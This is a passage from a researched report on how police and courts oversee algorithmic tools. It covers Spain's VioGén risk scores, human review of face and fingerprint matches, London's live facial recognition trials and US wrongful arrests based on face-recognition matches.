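In September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, ordered the state to pay the wife's parents and children €180,000. The court relied partly on a dissenting opinion from members of the Council of State, the government's advisory body. According to Estévez Mendoza, the dissenters found that only the wife had produced an injury report. She had also described forced sex, and there was an earlier complaint of threats, later withdrawn. The officers had not looked for witnesses.

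Accounts conflict about what the software did. Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, writes that the algorithm rated the risk as low and the officers then lowered it to "negligible". The present rule forbids lowering the rating. If the account is right, the officers overrode the tool and made its result worse. If it is wrong, they probably gave the tool incomplete answers and accepted its result. In neither case did the officers simply trust a machine over evidence they had properly recorded.

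The judge's reliance on the police rating is easier to see. Del Pozo Pérez, a law professor, calls the rating absolutely decisive for the refusal. It was one of three reasons the judge gave, which supports a weaker conclusion. But the judge treated it as independent support for the other two, even though it came from the same hurried investigation. Anything the officers failed to ask about was missing from both the file and the score.

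No law obliged the judge to follow the rating. Magro Servet (2021), a Supreme Court judge, explains in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* that the family's claim concerned the police assessment. Compensation for the judge's refusal would have required a separate procedure for judicial error. The court therefore attached liability to the officers who produced the rating, and did not rule on whether the judge should have considered more than the rating.

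One refusal cannot show how often this happens. Martínez Garay's team interviewed judges, lawyers and police officers and found no sign that courts generally apply the levels automatically. Magro Servet reports that courts grant about 71% of the protection orders requested. In 2019 and 2020, nearly nine in ten active cases were at negligible or low risk, so judges very likely granted orders to some women at those levels, unless women at higher risk made most of the requests.

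Martínez Garay worries more about judges who might act automatically on high ratings. Most women with such a rating suffer no further attack. Sending a patrol car past a woman's home because of a false positive is tolerable, but restricting a man's liberty because of one is much harder to defend.

### The Eticas audit and the ministry

Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018 and, after a member of parliament intervened, met several times with the officials in charge. It offered a free, confidential audit with access to the system. The ministry did not take up the offer and never granted Eticas's request for the data. Eticas then worked from the outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors. They interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén, surveyed seven lawyers, and analysed public records on 126 women whose partners had killed them after an earlier police report.

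The interviews are most useful for showing what happens before the system calculates a score. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered in shock after an attack, and some found the questions ambiguous. One woman said that officers in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country, but officers in another accepted it and the system rated her at high risk. About 35% did not know what level they had received. The sample is small and came through a support network, as Eticas acknowledges, so the percentages may not hold for all women in the system. Even so, a validated formula will give a misleading result whenever the answers are poor, and checking the formula alone would not reveal the problem.

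Eticas's statistical findings are less secure. It concludes that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children, because 6 of 21 such victims had received protection, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. But the records show whether a judge granted each woman a protection order, not the score VioGén gave her. With only 21 women in one group, a difference of that size could also easily arise by chance.

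Eticas also claims that the system gives only as many "extreme" ratings as the police have resources for. Resources influenced the cut-offs when the developers set them, but the 2025 order states that the cut-offs do not change while the system is in use, so a busy month should not lower anyone's rating.

The main dispute is over whether officers or the system make the decisions. Eticas regards VioGén as an automated system in practice, given the 95% figure, and argues that the law should require independent audits of it. José Luis González Álvarez, one of the developers, wrote in 2016 that the protocol was never meant to replace officers with a machine, only to give them a tool for their daily work. The ministry takes the same position in its 2025 order, which states that the officer makes the final decision and may disagree with the system. The order does not answer the objection that officers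 seldom use this authority.

### What changed in 2025

The ministry's new protocol and platform, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025. The clearest change to the tool is that it no longer has a "negligible" risk level. According to the order, the name was inaccurate because some women rated at that level later suffered serious attacks. Cases formerly rated negligible now count as low risk, with more frequent reviews if a court measure is in force.

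A judge can no longer cite a finding of "no risk observed" as grounds for refusing an order. But removing that level also makes "low" less informative. If the other cut-offs stayed the same, the new low level would have covered 87% of active cases in 2021, from women with almost no indicators to women just below the medium cut-off.

Other rules require officers, before the score appears, to try to check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and to limit "not known" answers. They can redo the form within 72 hours, until the file goes to court. They must also tell the woman her level and the main reasons for it, which gives her a chance to point out what they missed. These rules address the failures in the González Escarramán case better than a new formula would.

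Under VioGén 2, officers can still raise the risk level but not lower it. Sanz Gallardo argues that the system aims to widen human oversight, and better information may help with that. But the rules on assessment do not require officers to record their own view before they see the level, or to give a reason for accepting it, so an officer who used to click "agree" without thinking can still do so.

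Judges receive a report that shows the risk level and how the officer marked each indicator. It includes a warning if the system detects a possible risk of homicide, a danger to children or a man with a record of violence against other women. For the first two, it recommends further assessment by the court. A judge can see, for example, that an officer marked "not known" next to sexual violence, and ask about it at the hearing. Reassessments go to the court only if the level has risen.

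There is little evidence so far of the reform's effects. In March 2026 Madrid's regional government (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026) asked for a review of the new protocol because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated at low risk. Four deaths are too few to judge a system that rates most women at low risk. A month later, Ground News' *The new VioGén-2 system will improve risk assessment in gender-based violence* (2026) reported that the ministry had awarded a contract to review and improve the system's instruments. Neither report gives a new acceptance rate, so it is still unknown whether officers raise more risk levels than they did in 2014, or whether they raise the right ones.

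## How people check fingerprint and face matches

Fingerprint and face searches are easier to study than risk scores. A risk score is a prediction, so nobody can tell at the time whether an officer was right to accept it. A print or photograph either comes from a particular person or does not, so researchers can give people searches with known answers and count their mistakes. They have found that most people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces, with or without a machine, and that a machine's ranking, label or score can sway people's judgment.

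### What a database search returns

A face search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that is often a still from a surveillance camera. Software turns the face into a string of numbers, usually 128 to 512 of them, as Carragher and Hancock (2022) explain in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. The software then compares this string with the string for every photograph in a database and ranks the photographs by similarity score. The reviewer sees the top of the ranking, called the candidate list, and decides which candidate, if any, is the person in the probe image. Fingerprint examiners work with similar lists from the Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS).

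In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) use court documents to reconstruct the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The database held about 49 million images, including Michigan driver's licence and arrest photos. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates for a poor-quality still of a thief. An expired licence photo of Williams came ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. His current licence photo was also in the database but appeared on neither list. Whether an analyst saw Williams's face therefore depended on which algorithm ran and which of his photos it compared.

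A face search ranks people in a database by similarity, so if the culprit is not in the database, the most similar innocent person ranks first. An agency can set a threshold, or minimum score, so that some searches return nobody. But a high threshold also discards some correct matches, especially when the image being searched is poor. To avoid missing the culprit, reviewers may have to look through more than 100 faces, according to *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, which White, Towler and colleagues submitted as evidence to the UK Parliament in 2021.

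Larger databases contain more lookalikes. If a random innocent person has a chance *p* of scoring above the threshold for a given probe image, a search of a database containing *N* innocent people will flag *N* × *p* of them on average. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table uses a hypothetical *p* of one in a million.

| Innocent people in the database | Average number flagged | Chance of at least one |
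|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 49,000,000 | 49 | almost 100% |

As a database grows, the faces on a fixed-length list of candidates become more alike. The closest of 49 million strangers will usually resemble the culprit far more than the closest of 10,000. Fingerprint examiners have the same difficulty with "close non-matches", prints from different people that look very similar. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) note in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that these carry a greater risk of false identification.

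### What algorithm tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition software. In one round, NIST used recent police mugshots to search a database of 1.6 million older ones. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports that the leading algorithms put the right person among the top ten candidates in 80% to 97% of searches. Those figures are more than a decade old, and by 2022 many systems could outperform all but the best human observers, according to Carragher and Hancock.

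In a test of this kind, a search succeeds if the right photograph is near the top of the results. The reviewer still has to find it, and notice when it is missing. In evidence to Parliament, White and colleagues added that the test conditions were easier than police work. The people in the test images mostly faced the camera in good light, and the databases were often smaller than those investigators search. Software vendors also knew what kinds of image to prepare for.

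### Errors on candidate lists

White, Dunn and colleagues used real passport photographs to test how well people review the matches that face recognition software suggests. For each of 1,224 Australian applicants, they had commercial software pick the eight most similar people from a database of more than a million. In half of the trials, they replaced the least similar of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant (for adults, taken almost ten years earlier on average). They then shuffled the faces and asked 36 students whether the applicant was among them and, if so, which one.

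The students were right in 45.1% of trials with adult applicants, 41.1% with adolescents and 39.0% with children. The applicant was absent from half of the lists, so a person who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%. That person would have caught no fraud, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the students, but it still indicates how unreliable their choices were.

In a second experiment, White and colleagues tested passport officers who used the software in their daily work. The 24 officers who reviewed such lists as one of many checks had been in the job for 8.2 years on average, yet they did no better than 48 untrained people, so years of routine practice seem to have added little. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their time on detailed comparisons, beat both groups by 20 percentage points. Because there were only seven, the size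 of their advantage is uncertain. It is also unclear whether they did better because of their training or because the passport office had chosen people with a talent for faces.

In NIST's test, the software used in the study put the right person in the top eight about 90% of the time. If reviewers then recognise that person in 45% of cases, the figure Carragher and Hancock take from the study, the software and reviewers together would find the right person about 40% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because the two percentages come from different sets of photographs.

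Participants made these errors because the task was hard, not because of automation bias. The faces were in random order and had no scores, so the software gave participants nothing to defer to except the list itself. Investigators often have a harder task, with longer lists and worse pictures. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the lists grew longer.

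Merino and colleagues asked 100 people to compare sharp photographs with shrunken ones. Face recognition systems typically work better with at least 64 pixels between the centres of the eyes. At 10 pixels, people were right 50.7% of the time, which is about chance, and at 5 pixels they were right 35.9% of the time. Their confidence stayed high, at 77% and 70.7%. In an earlier study that Merino and colleagues summarise, the accuracy of 17 trained reviewers also fell with image quality, from between 94% and 99% on the best pictures to between 45% and 54% on the worst.

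### The effect of rank and labels

The order in which possible fingerprint matches are listed can change what examiners conclude. In 2012, Itiel Dror and colleagues ran unknown fingerprints through AFIS and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. According to Stewart and Kukucka, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

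These examiners gave weight to a print's position in the list, even though the position contained no information about whether the print matched. Examiners who expect the list to be in order of similarity have good reason to start at the top, but their decision to call two prints a match should depend on the prints. The finding is especially relevant because the participants were working examiners rather than volunteers. It has led some in the profession to propose shuffling lists and hiding the scores.

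Information unrelated to software can also sway fingerprint examiners. In another experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) examined how being told whether two faces match changes a person's judgment of them. In Maryland, 376 paid volunteers compared 12 pairs of faces on paper and rated their certainty on a seven-point scale. Some saw the pairs without labels. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed that either a computer or another person had made the decision. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of the labelled group and "different" for the other half, so half of the labels were right. The results below exclude 33 volunteers who misjudged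 pairs of celebrities.

| What volunteers saw | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

A "same" label therefore produced eight more false matches per 100 pairs of strangers than a "different" label did. To find out why, Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from that person's readiness to say "yes". If *H* is the rate of correct "same" answers and *F* the rate of false ones, and *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

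*sensitivity* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*criterion* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher criterion means that two faces must look more alike before a person calls them the same. The criterion was 0.05 with "same" labels and 0.27 with "different" labels, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Sensitivity was 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" labels, a difference within the margin of error. The volunteers needed less resemblance to accept a match when the label suggested one, but their ability to tell the faces apart did not measurably change.

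This shift would improve decisions if the labels were usually right, but it does harm when they are wrong, and most labels in a database search are wrong. Each face on a candidate list is there because the software rated it as similar to the probe image. That similarity is weak evidence of a match, but at most one person on the list can be the right one.

Labels from a human had almost the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also found that people gave no more weight to an algorithm's predictions about a teacher than to a person's. Some apparent deference to machines may be a readiness to go along with any earlier decision.

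People who are good at recognising faces may still be swayed by someone else's judgement. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 lay people short videos of someone walking down a corridor, then a face, and in some trials told them that another person had or had not found a match. Being correctly told that the faces matched made participants faster, more confident and more accurate. Those who scored higher on a test of face memory were no less influenced. However, only one participant qualified as a "super-recogniser", so the study provides little evidence about the super-recognisers whom some police forces recruit.

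### Random confidence scores

Many face recognition systems show a score beside each candidate. Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the score biases the person who reads it. They recruited 149 US adults online to act as forensic examiners. Each saw a surveillance picture of a real robbery suspect beside pictures of three men who looked similar but were presumably innocent. The researchers had randomly assigned the men "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated how closely each man resembled the suspect, from 1 to 7, and then chose the culprit or answered "none of them".

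| Random score | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 people who chose a culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores affected the ratings: participants rated a man about one point more like the suspect when his score was 98 than when it was 84. But the scores had no detectable effect on whom participants accused. The man with the highest score was chosen by 38 people, the man with the middle score by 35 and the man with the lowest by 37. Stewart and Kukucka had predicted that the scores would affect both the ratings and the accusations.

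The scores may have changed how the faces looked to participants, but not by enough to determine their choice. Participants may also have partly copied the numbers, because they had learned that a higher score meant greater similarity according to the algorithm and then had to rate similarity with that score in view. Either way, the result is not evidence that high scores lead people to identify the wrong man.

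This result doesn't show that scores are harmless, either. There were only 110 choices, so the true share that went to the top-scoring man could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 43%. All three scores were also high, and a reviewer might react more strongly to a 98 next to a 60.

The participants were lay people who earned $2.65 each and faced no consequences for mistakes. Most of them failed an attention check that asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one error, but that would have left only 21 of the 149 participants, so they kept everyone. Inattention usually hides an effect instead of creating one, so the difference in ratings is probably real. But inattention does weaken the finding about choices, because people who had not taken in the scores could not have followed them.

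In a separate task, the same participants saw three other men with random biographical details. They most often picked the one who had supposedly committed similar crimes before. This may mean that a criminal record persuades people more than a number does, but the two tasks used different faces, a different crime and men of different races, so they cannot be compared directly.

The most worrying result, which was unrelated to the scores, is that most people accused an innocent man in the first task. None of the three men was the robber, but only 37 people, about a quarter, correctly answered "none of them". The other 110 who answered each chose the man who seemed the best match.

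### People working with an accurate system

The experiments with random scores and shuffled lists removed any useful information from the machine's output. Carragher and Hancock instead gave people a system that was nearly always right. In their first experiment, 99 people judged 84 pairs of faces on their own, then another 84. For the second set, 53 of them saw the computer's answer, "same" or "different", beneath each pair. These participants knew that 97.6% of its answers were correct and that they should correct it when they thought it was wrong.

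| | Alone | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the computer's answers | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| People without help | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| The system alone | | 97.6% |

The system's answers helped, but participants who saw them still did much worse than the system alone. It made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while they averaged about 14. At most two of those 14 can have come from accepting a wrong answer, so at least 12 came from overruling a right one. When participants would otherwise have been wrong, they switched to the system's correct answer only about a third of the time. The bail officials in Kentucky and Dane County relied on their tools a little less, roughly a fifth of the time.

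The same people also trusted the system when it was wrong. When it identified two different people as the same person, accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points from its unaided level, compared with 2.6 points in the group without help. This figure rests on only two pairs of faces, but a later experiment points the same way. Carragher and Hancock made a system fail only on pairs that people found easy, with unaided accuracy above 89%, and participants still often failed to correct its errors. In the first experiment, people who were better at matching faces were no better at using the system's answers. In the experiment that told people how similar the system rated the two faces, accuracy rose to 86.6%, still far below the system's own 97.6%.

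The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made a similar mistake when they overrode recommendations they should have kept. The experiment does not justify police dropping the reviewer and accepting the software's answer, because the software's errors were simulated. The real algorithm classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers had to choose pairs near its threshold and mark them as errors.

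That conclusion does not carry over to a database search. In the experiment, half of the pairs showed the same person. On a list of 243 candidates, at most one is the culprit, assuming that nobody appears twice. The simulated system wrongly matched one in 42 pairs of strangers, and at that rate it would match about six innocent people on such a list. The real number would probably be higher, because the search software selects people who resemble the probe image. A reviewer has to reject them, and the passport study suggests that most reviewers are poor at this.

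### Live facial recognition in London

Field evidence on these decisions comes from the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned people in the street and compared their faces with a watchlist of wanted people. When a face scored above 0.55, the system sent an alert, and officers in a control room decided whether it was credible. If they thought it was, colleagues nearby tried to stop the person and check their identity. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched six deployments from start to finish for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*.

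Fussey and Murray counted 42 alerts that officers could have acted on. Officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and identity checks on the other 22 showed that the system had been right about eight. The split in the table below comes from Fussey and Murray's log of individual alerts.

| | First 7 alerts | Other 35 alerts | All 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
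| Officers rejected the alert | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Officers accepted all of the first seven alerts, up to midway through the third deployment, and six were wrong. Early briefings may have encouraged them. One said that an alert was never proof of identity, but also that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". Once officers began to reject alerts, nearly half of their stops found the right person. Some rejections were easy because the two faces differed in sex or ethnicity. Nobody checked the identities of the people officers let pass, so it is unknown how many were wanted.

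Because time was so short, the formal reviewer was often not the person who decided whether to stop someone. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still assessing the alert, and each time this led to an attempted stop. At the last deployment, officers on the street received the alerts on handheld devices, and at least five times they made the decision to stop someone. In two cases they caught a wanted person, and in the other three they stopped someone the control room had already ruled out. In an earlier case, an officer ran out to stop a man while colleagues were starting to conclude that he was too different in age, but he turned out to be the wanted man.

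Since these trials, the Metropolitan Police have raised the threshold to 0.64. Their record, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*, lists 13 confirmed false alerts among about 2,400 from January to early September 2026, or roughly one in 190. It lists a few dozen others as true but unconfirmed. In the trials, at least 14 of 42 alerts were wrong. At the present threshold, the last four trial deployments would have produced three alerts instead of 37. All three were correct, but five other correct alerts would have been lost. Scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable, but the example shows how a higher threshold can reduce false alerts and also miss more suspects.

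The force's own "false alert rate" looks far lower still because it divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned. In Croydon on January 9, 2026, one of nine alerts was false, or 11%, but the Metropolitan Police list the rate as 0.01% because the cameras scanned 7,720 faces. The choice of what to divide by also explains a dispute over the earlier trials, for which White and colleagues noted published false positive rates of both 0.1% and 80%. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the rate per alert, because the rate per face describes the risk to a passer-by.

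The improvement appears to come mostly from more accurate alerts, with less sign that officers check them better. In the year to September 2025 the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six, according to the *Thames Gazette*, and none of the false alerts led to an arrest. Eight of the ten were black, BBC News reported, though the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Acting on six of ten false alerts is not clearly better than in the trials, when officers stopped 14 wrong people and rejected 16 alerts that were probably mostly wrong, though ten cases are too few for a firm comparison. When almost every alert is right, officers get little practice in recognising a wrong one.

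Officers can also continue a mistaken stop after the evidence against it is plain. *South West Londoner* reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. If that account is right, this is the strong form of automation bias.

Live alerts are easier to check than most candidate lists, because the cameras take fresh pictures and the London watchlist has fewer than 20,000 entries. Results still vary with the setting. In a trial on London's railways, police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). Police also search the Police National Database with pictures from past crimes. In December 2025, the UK's data protection regulator, the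 ICO, said it had only just learned of "historical bias" in the algorithm used for these searches (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). Four years earlier, White and colleagues had told Parliament that too little was known about how police used such searches, and that operational tests of live systems had not reported the accuracy of the people operating them.

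## Arrests made on a face match

Police who act on a wrong face match can jail an innocent person. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for one of the people arrested, counts 15 publicly known cases in the United States. It alleges that in every case a witness or an officer looked at the face and wrongly confirmed the match before the arrest.

Under American law, a resemblance alone is not enough to justify an arrest. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that the Fourth Amendment ordinarily requires police to have a warrant supported by probable cause before they search or seize. For an arrest, probable cause means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. To get a warrant, an officer sets out those facts in a sworn statement, called an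 affidavit, and a judge decides whether they establish probable cause.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, at his home in Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. This is one of the best-documented cases because the ACLU complaint quotes the police notes, the witness's statement and the warrant. But the complaint is one side's account, and it makes some of its claims only "upon information and belief".

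On the night of November 2, 2023, a man twice asked a girl under 12 to leave the restaurant with him. The next morning an officer watched the surveillance footage and photographed the screen with his phone. The man's face in the photos was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Scott O'Connell, who became the lead investigator a week later, spoke to the restaurant's manager. She said she had seen the man several times before and called him a regular customer. O'Connell searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender registry, found no suspect, and sent pictures of the man to neighbouring police agencies.

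A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through face recognition software and emailed O'Connell on December 15. O'Connell noted "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". That figure is a similarity score, not a 93% chance that both pictures show the same person. The ACLU believes that the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored, and there is no sign that O'Connell asked.

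O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied, "I'm convinced it's you."

In January O'Connell asked for a search of license plate readers, the roadside cameras that record passing cars. They had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. He also requested a photo array, six photographs with five of them showing "fillers", people known to be innocent. A colleague showed it to the restaurant manager, but nobody showed the girl any photographs. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

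The case file then has no entries for more than six months. On July 31, 2024, O'Connell sent a warrant request to the local prosecutors at the State Attorney's Office. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

| Person | What the person relied on | What the person lacked or set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant who ran the search | Phone pictures of a screen | A clear image of the face |
| Lead investigator | The sergeant's "93% match" | Dillon's denial, his scar, the plate search and the remark about a regular customer |
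| Restaurant manager | Six photographs chosen because of the match | A fresh memory and a full view of the incident |
| Prosecutors | The investigator's warrant request | Any recorded check of their own |
| Judge | The investigator's affidavit | The facts that the investigator had left out |
| Arresting deputy | The signed warrant | Any part in the investigation |

The affidavit gave the judge what looked like two reasons to suspect Dillon, the face match and the manager's identification. It omitted his denial, the plate search, the poor quality of the pictures, the distance to his home and the manager's belief that the culprit was a regular. It stated that the manager had given a description similar to the victim's, but did not mention that she had been busy working and had not seen or heard everything the man did.

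None of the omitted facts proves that Dillon was innocent, since plate readers do not cover every road and guilty people also deny crimes. But few people are regulars at a restaurant 300 miles from home, and a judge who knew where Dillon lived would have had an obvious reason to ask how he could be one.

Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24, about two months after the arrest. Officials involved in the case placed the responsibility elsewhere. The deputy told Dillon during the arrest that "it's all Jacksonville". Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead with a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose sergeant had reported the match, said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause.

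It is unclear which software made the match. The ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026) identified it as FACES, a system that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for agencies across Florida, and named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. The amended complaint, filed a month later, drops that sheriff as a defendant and no longer names the system. A judge would have needed to know which software it was to find out how it had performed in accuracy tests.

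### Why the array was not a second piece of evidence

The manager had seen the culprit herself, but her identification confirmed the match less than it seemed to, because Dillon was in the array only because software had found that he looked like the culprit. When a match is wrong, the police show the witness an innocent person who resembles the culprit. They usually choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers tend to look less like the culprit than the suspect does. A witness who picks the most familiar face will therefore tend to repeat the software's mistake.

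Suppose police show arrays to witnesses in 100 cases, the suspect is guilty in 20 of them, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect half the time. If police found the suspects through something unrelated to looks, such as the location of a stolen phone, witnesses might pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time. That rate might rise to 30% if police used a face search, because the innocent suspects would be lookalikes.

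| How police found the suspect | Guilty suspects picked, of 20 | Innocent suspects picked, of 80 | Share of picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to looks | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Face search | 10 | 24 | 29% |

In the first row, an identification raises the chance that the suspect is guilty from 20% to 71%. In the second, it raises the chance only to 29%, although the witnesses are just as honest and remember just as well. The percentages are invented, but an identification is always weaker evidence when innocent suspects look more like the culprit. A witness's certainty does not solve the problem, because an honest witness can be certain that a close lookalike is the culprit.

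More than half of the 15 known cases involved a photo array, according to the ACLU. In two others, those of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, an officer confirmed the match by eye. This check has the same weakness as an array, because the officer is judging the same resemblance.

Independent evidence has to come from something other than the face. In Dillon's case it may have been easy to get. The man in the footage collected food without ordering at the counter, which suggests he had ordered through an app linked to a phone number, an email address or a payment card. The ACLU believes the police never asked McDonald's for the order records.

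### How often it happens

In January 2025 the Washington Post published *Arrested by AI*, an investigation of what police do after a face match. Few departments keep detailed records of their face searches, so the reporters reviewed documents from 23 that did. They found that 15, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules.

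The finding makes it hard to treat Dillon's arrest as the work of one careless officer, but it doesn't show that two-thirds of American police departments make such arrests. The 23 were the ones with usable records, and a department counts towards the 15 whether it made one such arrest or a hundred. The Post examined what evidence police had, so some of the people arrested may have been guilty.

At the time, the Post knew of eight wrongful arrests. The ACLU's count had reached 15 by July 2026, but it leaves out some cases. Its complaint omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested in Kentucky, and a man named Killinger, arrested in Reno, both of whom have sued. It also omits Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., whose case opens an article by Fan (2025) in the *Minnesota Law Review*. A company's face recognition program, rather than a police search, had wrongly matched Murphy to an armed robber. The complaint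 does include Willie Allen Lynch, arrested in Jacksonville after a $50 cocaine sale in 2015. Lynch maintains that the match was false but could not get the records he needed to challenge it.

The count will probably rise even if police make no further mistakes, because cases take years to come to light. In June 2021, police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, at the request of Maryland police, and her case became public in April 2026. Other defendants may never learn that a face search led police to them, which is one reason Fan proposes that defendants receive notice before trial.

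Nobody knows how many face searches American police run. Florida's FACES system alone handles more than 8,000 a month, or about 96,000 a year, according to the ACLU of Florida. Comparing the 15 or 20 known wrongful arrests in a decade with the number of searches would understate the error rate, because many searches lead to no arrest. A fair error rate would be the number of wrongful arrests divided by the number of all arrests that followed a match, but neither number is known.

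### Rules that called a match a lead

Jacksonville Beach police already had a rule against what happened to Dillon. Since April 2022 a written order had described results from FACES as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to base any action on the department's "own identity determination". The ACLU objects that the order did not explain what such a determination involves. An officer could reasonably read it to mean that showing a witness an array was enough.

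Kentucky made rules for the software too. A state law, reproduced by FindLaw, required a working group to publish a model policy by January 1, 2024, covering how search results relate to probable cause. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's policy allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but it leaves the percentage blank for each police agency to fill in. Under a policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause to arrest or obtain a search warrant".

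The accuracy requirement covers only the software. The probable cause rule covers what officers do with a match, but as quoted, it establishes only that a match is not enough, without specifying what would be.

Local rules are also easy to avoid. At least twenty jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition, by the ACLU's count. But The Marshall Project (2025), citing the Post, reports that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, got around restrictions by asking other agencies to run searches for them. Dillon's case involved a similar handover, although nothing suggests anyone meant to evade a rule. One agency ran the search and another made the case for arrest, so the person who swore the affidavit had not seen the candidate list.

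### What Detroit changed

Detroit has adopted a stricter rule after three wrongful arrests. Its police held Robert Williams for about 30 hours in January 2020 over a theft from a shop. Jones (2026) recounts in *The Face of Criminality* that officers showed Williams the surveillance pictures only after he had spent a night in custody, and that he told them, "No, this is not me."

Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled. It paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years:

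- Police may not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo array.
- They may not put a candidate from a face search into an array unless independent and reliable evidence already links that person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
- The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

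The second rule would have made the biggest difference to Dillon. O'Connell had only the match when he asked for the array, so under Detroit's rules the manager would never have seen Dillon's photograph. Unlike the instruction to "treat it as a lead", the rule specifies when the independent evidence must exist. Indiana likewise forbids arrests based only on a match and an array.

The latest Detroit arrest on the ACLU's list is from February 2023, before the settlement. That is encouraging but weak evidence that the rules work, because some wrongful arrests have taken a long time to become public.

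### How courts have responded

The clearest ruling so far concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. According to the complaint, the department's policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads.

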